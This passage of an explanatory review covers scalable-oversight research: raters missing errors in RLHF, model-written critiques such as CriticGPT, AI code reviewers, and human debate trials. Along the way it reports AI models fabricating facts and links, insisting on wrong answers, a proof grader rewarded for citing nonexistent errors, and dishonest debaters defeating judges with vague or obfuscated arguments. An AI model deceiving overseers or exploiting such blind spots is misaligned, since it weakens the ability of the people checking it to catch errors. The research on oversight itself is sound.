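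Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a real study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Similarly, the false answer about ibuprofen could accurately quote a medical website on how the two drugs act on different parts of the body, but leave out the warning further down the page. A rater who checked the quotation carefully would find nothing wrong with it. Neither team measured how often selective evidence misled raters.

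Nakano and colleagues warned that citations could also lead users to rely on WebGPT too much, because they made its answers look more authoritative.

### Fact-checking by Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic's raters had no sources to consult unless they found their own. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they held open-ended conversations with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. About 80% of the data came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who earned a fixed amount per task. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, and did not screen them for agreement.

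Bai and colleagues told these workers that "lying isn't helpful". On a separate page of detailed instructions, they asked workers to fact-check specific claims, warned that the model often made up facts, statistics and websites, and told them to be very suspicious of links. But they did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Anyone can test a link in a few seconds, so this problem was specific to the contractors. They were paid per task, which encouraged them to move quickly, and nobody was checking their choices against correct answers.

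Crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of about 320 comparisons. Corrected for chance as in the summarization projects above, their agreement was about half the figure for OpenAI's 2020 raters.

| Project | What raters could consult | Agreement with researchers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | The full Reddit post | 77% | 54% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Quotations from web pages | 74% | At most 48% |
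| Bai and colleagues | Whatever they looked up themselves | 63% | 26% |

The middle figure is an upper limit because OpenAI counted half an agreement when one rating was neutral and the other expressed a preference, which slightly raises the rate expected by chance.

The 63% could reflect disagreements about what was helpful as well as factual errors, and Bai and colleagues did not separate the two. They suspected that the sample was unusually difficult because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They had also found that workers who discussed harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores from their peers, so low agreement can result from more ambitious conversations.

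Much of the disagreement was probably random. The largest reward model was trained only on crowdworkers' choices, yet it matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This would be expected if training on many choices averaged out individual mistakes.

But the reward model also made some confident errors, all favoring the same kind of answer. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. In the other, it gives a polished explanation but wrongly says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 to win. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second reply. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the reward model may have failed partly because the replies were unlike the model-written text it was trained on.

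The trained assistant made subtler mistakes. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", it gave a fluent etymology with small errors that, according to Bai and colleagues, most readers would struggle to detect without a reference work. They concluded that human feedback no longer properly penalizes errors this subtle, and that it may be the wrong way to train models to be honest.

### Code as a motive before it was a measurement

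Computer code is a common example of output that raters cannot judge, but none of the RLHF projects discussed so far reported how often raters approved faulty programs. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models trained on code, using ratings of ordinary conversations. They then tested the models' programming ability with HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic tests. The models improved, but this does not show whether raters could have recognized a program that failed the tests.

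The paper includes a conversation that shows why people worried about answers raters could not check. An Anthropic researcher asked why a program running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, was ignoring the signal to shut down. The model replied that Kubernetes was probably not passing the signal on. When the researcher pointed out that the documentation emphasizes this signal, the model wrongly insisted that Kubernetes does not send it by default. A rater unfamiliar with Kubernetes would have had little reason to prefer a less confident reply, but this is one anecdote, and nobody was rating the conversation.

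The study of missed security vulnerabilities that Casper and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring rater failure, but it examined people using coding assistants, not raters choosing between outputs. As of mid-2022, rater failure on code was a plausible reason to study scalable oversight, but no one had yet demonstrated it in RLHF. Later experiments measured it using model-written critiques and models trained against hurried raters.

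Code suited such experiments because tests can show whether a program works without relying on anyone's opinion. No such test exists for book summaries or long answers, which is one reason the projects of 2021 and 2022 produced more evidence about how raters worked than about how often they were wrong.

### What more time or better tools would have fixed

None of the four projects gave the same raters the same outputs under different conditions, so the causes of these failures are partly inferred. The broken links are the easiest case, since a program could have checked them or Anthropic could have paid raters for the extra seconds. The raters already knew enough to reject the Red Bull answers, but they needed a better rule about slogans and fiction.

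Raters who read the books could identify errors in the summaries, so giving raters time to read would have fixed most of the problems. But this cost more than 50 times as much as having them judge a single piece, so it was not a realistic way to train a model. Access to the original text would have been a cheaper improvement, but raters would have looked up only the errors they already suspected, and a phrase like "her hand in marriage" would not have made them suspicious.

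A good dictionary would probably have been enough to check the history of "gaol". It is less clear what raters would have needed to catch other factual errors. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, because raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. WebGPT's mistakes typically arose when it paraphrased or combined its sources. A patient rater could catch some of these by comparing the answer with the quotations line by line, but checking a technical passage may also require knowledge that the rater doesn't have.

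Extra time is least useful against selective quotation if the rater spends it rereading the same quotations. A search engine would help a rater who thought to look for contrary evidence, and a pharmacist might already know about a warning that the quotations leave out. When no available rater has the relevant knowledge, the problem becomes a capability gap.

Both teams suggested using another model to find what the first had left out. Menick and colleagues proposed an opponent that quotes evidence against the answer, and Nakano and colleagues proposed training models to find evidence on both sides. Both cited the 2018 debate paper, and later debate trials also gave judges quoted snippets. With an opponent, raters would not have to search for contrary evidence themselves, but they would still have to decide which of two well-chosen quotations to believe.

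## Critiques written by models, from summaries to code

A rater who misses a flaw in an answer may still recognize it when someone else points it out. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques, each a short statement of one flaw, and measured how many more flaws raters found when they could read them. For the false answer about ibuprofen, a useful critique would be that the drug can raise blood pressure, which a rater could look up in a minute.

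### Learning to criticize from raters

The model's main task was to summarize a text's content on a particular topic. Contractors paid by the hour by OpenAI wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries based on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, and the model learned to imitate their work. The contractors then wrote about 15,000 critiques, mostly of the model's summaries. In a final round, they made about 42,000 judgments of whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful.

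In one story, the narrator describes a quiet king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

A single model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning, to write summaries, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, write critiques, and estimate the probability that a rater would find a critique helpful. The critic therefore had access to whatever the summarizer had learned.

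### Eight suggestions for each answer

In the main experiment, raters wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. The summarized passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some raters worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's helpfulness scores with the most helpful first, and could adopt any of them with a click.

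Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a rater wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six other raters, who had not seen the text before, each critiqued one of the summaries, with or without help.

With help from the model's critiques, raters found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Raters could have been accepting bad critiques, so the team asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to check the critiques. These writers knew which flaw they had planted, and they also judged whether each critique was valid.

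| Per 100 misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27 | 45 |
| Planted flaws missed | 73 | 55 |
| Valid critiques | 62 | 96 |
| Invalid critiques (estimated) | 23 | 39 |

The share of critiques that the authors considered valid barely changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it. This implies that invalid critiques increased along with valid ones, as the last row shows. Each detection rate has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point improvement is probably real, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

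Even with help, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

Raters who saw the model's critiques also relied heavily on them. They adopted about as many as unassisted raters found alone, and edited only 15% of those. Since their total was only 50% higher, they must have written about half as many critiques of their own, although some of the ones they didn't write would have duplicated the model's.

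### Flaws that a model can detect but not state

If a model can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why, the rater has nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well the same model could generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them.

To compare the three abilities on one scale, the team measured how much each improved the model's answers:

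- For generation, the model writes one answer, which serves as the baseline.
- For discrimination, it writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- For critique, it writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less damaging critique wins.

People then compare the chosen answer with the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the first of the two answers, and the method picks the better one with probability p. Half the time it picks the baseline, which counts as half a win. Otherwise it picks the second answer, which is better with probability p.

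win rate = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A method that picks at random has a win rate of 50%, one that is right 70% of the time has a win rate of 60%, and a perfect one reaches 75%.

For summaries, discrimination improved the answers more than critique did, and the gap did not shrink as models got larger. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Critique had an advantage on these tasks because a program that knew the right answers checked each critique, so the model could guess at a flaw and get credit if it happened to be right.

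A model could detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that it might recognize the writing style of a rater whose summaries often have flaws, and so correctly predict that a summary is bad without finding anything wrong with it. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how.

If raters penalize only the flaws that a critic can explain, the model may learn during training to produce answers with flaws that are hard to explain.

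Using the discriminator's verdict directly would avoid this, but the discriminator also learns from human labels. If none of the raters know about a security vulnerability, they will label code that contains it as good, and the discriminator will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability well enough for a rater to confirm it.

### More care or more ability?

The critiques could have helped by making up for raters' inattention or by enabling raters to judge things they otherwise couldn't. Most of the evidence from 2022 points to inattention. Saunders and colleagues write that the task "isn't actually a hard task for human labelers". Their critic learned by imitating the same pool of raters it was helping, which they describe as a way of getting the raters to be "more careful". It was therefore unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have thought of, and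 its critiques were helpful much less often than those written by people.

The Alignment Forum post *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, by a former colleague of the team, gives a typical example. A misleading summary claimed that Israeli soldiers came to take a girl's mother in the winter of 1990. The model's critique corrected this, stating that they had taken her father. A rater without help also noticed the error, and anyone who found the right sentence could have confirmed it.

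Raters may not have read far enough to find such sentences. In an earlier trial, they spent about six minutes on each task and found an average of 0.74 flaws on their own, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. Just reading the passages in the main experiment would take 6 to 12 minutes at 240 words a minute, and raters were instructed to read only as much as necessary. If they spent a similar amount of time on each task there, many probably never saw the sentence that contradicted the summary.

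The critic seems to have helped roughly as much as a second rater would have. If two raters working alone each had a 27% chance of finding a planted flaw, and their chances were independent, at least one of them would find it 47% of the time. This is slightly better than one rater with the model's help. The real figure for two raters would be lower, because some flaws are harder for everyone.

The best argument for the other reading is that these raters had little reason to be careless. They were paid by the hour, could take as long as they liked, and were told to be thorough. However, the experiment had no condition in which raters read the whole passage twice or knew that the summary contained a flaw, so it is hard to tell how many of the 73 missed flaws they could have found alone.

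The raters could check each critique against the passage, so the experiment provides little evidence about a rater who reads a correct critique of a drug recommendation but cannot understand the reference that would confirm it.

It is also unclear whether finding more flaws leads to better ratings. The team had first tried using critiques to help raters choose between two answers, as in RLHF, and treated the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was within the noise. Getting a clearer result would have taken far more labeling, so the team switched to counting flaws.

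Raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, about as often as they agreed on which of two answers was better, so critiques were not obviously easier to judge than answers.

### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

OpenAI's next critic worked on a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review computer code. To get bugs with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle errors into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also tried to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least one time in three.

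The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Unlike most raters, these contractors knew where at least one bug was. They agreed with each other more often when they could compare the critiques with a description of a bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed the code without help from a model. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and so did ChatGPT when simply asked for a critique.

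In one example, a function should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT flagged this but also exaggerated the seriousness of other problems in the same program.

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why they had missed bugs. They concluded that it was mainly because contractors made fewer comments, then because they lacked domain knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then because the bugs were difficult. Better management might have reduced the largest part of the problem, although fifty minutes is already a long time to spend on a short piece of code, but part of it was a capability gap. This ranking is the researchers' impression, without counts to support it.

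The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

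Critiques did not necessarily make raters four times as good at finding problems. The first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, so it probably had more flaws to begin with. Some raters may also have accepted false criticisms. But even the 6% shows that first raters sometimes approved answers in which another rater, without help, saw a serious problem.

### False alarms and a test with right answers

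CriticGPT could find more bugs by making more comments, but it then also made more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 versions of each critique and changing the length bonus they used to choose among them. They did not know which balance would produce the best ratings.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The combined reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, but they had fewer false alarms, so the humans contributed mainly by removing mistakes. Reviews by people alone had the fewest false alarms. On bugs that raters had previously found in ChatGPT's code, other contractors preferred the combined reviews to human ones 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's own reviews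 to human ones 63% of the time.

In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques helped contractors choose the right answer. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick that one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power, because they had needed many attempts to get a correct solution from ChatGPT but generated only one critique of each program.

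In both the 2022 and the 2024 project, critiques helped raters list more flaws but did not measurably help them choose between answers. In the programming test, human accuracy fell sharply as problems got harder, so a critic that helped raters there would have been good evidence that critiques can do more than make up for inattention. Neither project trained a new model on the assisted ratings to see if it improved.

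The 2024 results also complicate the idea that discrimination measures what a model knows. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model to explain a flaw can evidently bring out knowledge that a yes-or-no verdict misses.

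### Help for professionals and practiced raters

If critiques help people find problems they would otherwise miss, they should also help careful professionals. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. They planted problems in small programs and compared reviews written from scratch with reviews that started from one by ChatGPT.

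ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers found a median of 50%, whether they worked alone or started from ChatGPT's reviews. If those who started from the reviews had searched as thoroughly as those working alone and added their findings to ChatGPT's, they would be expected to find about 71%, assuming that ChatGPT and the developers missed problems independently. Instead, they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Most of what they gained was minor, and they saved no time. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have finished their own.

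In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what kind of help works best for online workers judging whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups of workers saw different parts of this output.

The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60.5% of them, while workers without help were right about 69.3%. Showing workers only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped workers when it was right but misled them when it was wrong, so their accuracy did not improve significantly overall.

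The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of workers. By then, their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and the complete output, including verdicts and confidence scores, made workers less accurate. Weaker workers may have dropped out between rounds, which would explain some of the improvement. Even so, workers seem to have learned from practice at least part of what the AI had supplied.

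The fact-checker was more accurate than the workers, though, on the sentences it was confident about. In the first two rounds, the most accurate method was to accept its verdicts on those sentences and send the rest to groups of workers who saw the evidence. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

### Code review in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI turned code critiques into a product. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer based on the company's Codex coding models. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use, partly because it saw only a short piece of code. The new reviewer can search the whole project and run programs. In their tests, this led it to catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

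They also accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if its expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes through lost trust and needless work. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 37.5% sure. Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance for checking a model's work during training, when false alarms waste nobody's time and catching mistakes matters more.

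By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) a day from outside OpenAI. It also reviewed every pull request inside the company, where developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That suggests the comments were often useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* using bugs that people had already confirmed and fixed. On 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, the best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, described the known bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. A model released about five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

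The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterward. The second figure is more interesting for oversight because the original reviewers had missed these bugs. The benchmark doesn't show whether those reviewers were rushed or couldn't have found the bugs, or whether the AI's comments would have convinced them. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from inside a large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

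Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught only about a third of known defects, but two of the three types of reviewer tested could not run code or use tools. The third type was Google's Gemini Code Assist. 78.0% of its comments were useful, but it found just 8.1% of the defects, so a developer who judged it by its comments alone would have greatly overrated it.

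Some AI reviewers also approve mistakes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Two of the more thorough AI reviewers found only 3.9% and 3.2% of the problems that people had raised. One file referred to a folder that did not exist, and the AI reviewer praised the folder structure as correct. Yang and colleagues warn that human comments are a poor standard for judging AI reviews because they include trivial complaints and miss real problems, so such low percentages may exaggerate the weakness. But praising a folder that doesn't exist is an error regardless of what the human comments say, and it could mislead a rater more than silence would.

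Invented flaws also remain a problem when the overall verdict is right. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to grade mathematical proofs by matching experts' scores. It could earn the full reward for giving a bad proof a low score even if the errors it cited didn't exist. The developers trained a second model to check whether the cited errors existed and justified the score, and used its verdicts to train the grader. This resembles the "critiques of critiques" that Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2022.

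Some newer critic models learn with less direct human involvement. The method in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique if a judge finds that it identifies a real weakness and leads another model to fix it. But people still write critiques where models make mistakes that trained observers can see. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), Cen, Li and colleagues asked trained experts to critique a model's video descriptions, which the model then revised. They found that accurate, complete and constructive critiques produced better models. They screened, trained and gave incentives to the critique writers, much as OpenAI had done with its summary raters in 2020.

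Google DeepMind still included showing critiques to raters in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but warned that a persuasive explanation could lead them to always defer to the AI. In software, research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that people who do get involved often direct the AI agent instead of examining the code themselves.

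## Debate experiments with hired judges

A critique can be wrong too, and a rater who cannot judge an answer may be no better at judging a criticism of it. Debate gives the other side a chance to reply. Irving and colleagues proposed the following game in 2018:

1. Two AI agents read a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information.
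4. The agents train to win. Anything that raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

Once the agents have trained against each other, a user can take the answer from step 1 without watching any debates.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge never hears about flights, beaches or prices. If both agents are skilled, this does not matter, because Alice would have raised one of those subjects if she had expected to win on it.

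The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An agent defending the false answer about ibuprofen would have to explain away the blood-pressure warning as soon as its opponent quoted it, and each additional lie would give the opponent something else to attack. If honest agents win more often, training will favor honesty. Irving and colleagues regarded whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

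### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve, the class P. If a model proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, as with a completed sudoku, the judge can also answer questions in the class NP. Ordinary RLHF works this way, because raters evaluate answers they did not have to produce. With a debate of many turns, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE. This class includes deciding which player can force a win in a long board game, where a written proof might have to cover an enormous number of moves.

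Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no wrong figure to point to.

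The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits came fairly close to these conditions. The judge was a program that recognized the digit 59.4% of the time when it was given six random pixels of an image. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images, even though the lying agent could pick whichever false digit worked best.

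But that program had no prior opinion about the picture. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that nothing Bob said would persuade a judge who already accepted Alice's false answer.

### Whether people are good enough judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed a research program based on this worry. Language models could not yet debate, so the paper suggested experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge.

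Researchers expected debate to amplify both a judge's abilities and a judge's biases. A judge who follows arguments well could reach correct answers they would never find alone, while a biased judge would reward debaters for exploiting the bias. There might be a threshold of ability above which debate works and below which it makes matters worse. Majority voting has such a threshold. The majority of three independent judges is right 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

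Nobody knew whether people were good enough judges for debate to work. Irving and Askell wanted experiments to measure how well people judge by default, whether researchers can identify or train better judges, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They hoped to find "superjudges", comparable to the amateur forecasters who reliably outperform professionals.

They also listed what a fair test requires. The experimenters must know the right answer, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The full argument must be too long to fit in the debate, but the judge must be able to check some facts. Debaters who lie must not give themselves away, for instance by taking longer to reply.

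One of Irving and Askell's informal trials shows how a flaw in the rules can easily be mistaken for poor judging. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, but the honest debater had no way of knowing this, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, which solved the problem.

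### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

OpenAI began testing debate with human debaters and judges in 2019. The team included Paul Christiano and Long Ouyang, who also worked on the company's summarization projects. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that they first planned to show transcripts to many Mechanical Turk workers. They worried about the quality of the results, because even carefully screened workers try to finish as fast as possible, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

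The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. In one, the reader must work out whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Many early failures came from the rules. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team then had debaters break their arguments into separate claims and devoted each new round to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters responded by taking advantage of the 250-character limit on arguments, saying something vague and later insisting on whichever meaning suited them.

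To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken at the time it made a statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so a liar who has not settled the details in advance will probably contradict itself. AI systems can be copied this way, and the team approximated copying with human debaters by having them play in pairs.

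*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that remained after all these changes. A dishonest debater can build a long argument out of plausible steps, a few of which are false, without knowing which ones. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but can't find the false steps either.

Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. A debater who could always answer such questions could use the answers to find the factors. The dishonest debater can also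 claim that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably learn to recognize this particular trick, but they constructed less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

Better raters would not solve this problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to examine ten. The debaters don't know which step is false, so they can't tell the judge where to look. Even a judge who never makes a mistake will find the false step only 1% of the time, and otherwise will see ten correct steps, just as in an honest argument.

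The judge also cannot just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. A physicist could avoid the problem by answering from their own knowledge, but then the debate would be unnecessary. The capability gap here affects the debaters as well as the judge.

The finding also weakens the complexity argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, judges can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols that guarantee the honest side an advantage even with limited computation, but only for some questions. The same three researchers proposed another protocol in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. Its guarantee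 holds only if small changes in the probabilities that the debaters assign to individual claims have little effect on the answer.

### Crowdworkers with ninety seconds

Other researchers tested debate on easier material. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Anyone who reads the story can usually answer the questions, so the researchers limited the judges' time to make them less informed than the debaters.

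Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. They supported each argument with one to three quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers, because those are harder to defend.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored above 90% on a reading test. They could read the question for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds to look at the full story and any other material. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had quotations from both sides, and in the third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

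Workers with only the story were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised this to 72–74%. Adding the arguments as well lowered it slightly, to 68–72%.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, although the workers earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for each correct answer and could make more by hurrying. Parrish and colleagues mixed in easy questions to catch anyone who was not trying, and the typical worker got 89% of them right. Only 6% of workers did badly enough to lose access to the task. Workers who spent longer per task on average were no more accurate.

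Time pressure does not seem to explain the result either. Workers who saw the arguments typically answered after 57 seconds, with half a minute left. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference, although even two minutes may be too short to change how people approach the task.

Judges seemed to respond to superficial features. Each additional quotation made them about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and longer arguments were slightly more persuasive. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey afterward, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them misleading. These workers were no less accurate than the others, which suggests that the arguments contained little that judges could use.

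### Better judges and more time

Much of the same team tried again with more careful judges in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They received 144 applications through Upwork, rated 56 applicants as strong, and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who performed best.

These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They first saw one argument for each answer, as the crowdworkers had, and then a counter-argument to each. For comparison, they also judged questions with the story and quotations but no arguments. They marked their answers on a scale from confident in one option to confident in the other, and could abstain by choosing the middle.

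With arguments, judges chose the right answer 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. Without arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time both times. In this round, the bonuses made it worth answering if a judge was at least 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues raised this threshold to 75% in another round. The table shows the judges' second answers in both rounds.

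| Worth answering if | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% sure | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| At least 60% sure | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| At least 75% sure | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| At least 75% sure | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. With so few judges, a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed, but a benefit of ten points or more seems unlikely.

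The study makes it hard to blame the earlier result on rushed or indifferent crowdworkers, because the new judges had applied for the job, proved themselves in a pilot and had much more time than they usually needed. In the pilot, they typically took 73 seconds to read the first arguments and quotations and reach a judgment. The writing was not obviously at fault either. When the researchers rated a sample of the arguments, those on both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10, and most of the counter-arguments responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

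But giving judges more time also made them less dependent on the debaters. In five minutes, someone who reads 240 words a minute can read about a quarter of a story, or follow the quotations straight to the relevant scene. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some travelers. The wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters, and the counter-argument was that the story mentions no bounty hunters. This was useful, but a judge could have found it by searching the text.

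The researchers had also selected judges by how well they answered questions with access to the story, a skill that may differ from telling honest arguments from dishonest ones. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, so no judge could reliably pick the official one from the arguments alone.

### Debates that helped

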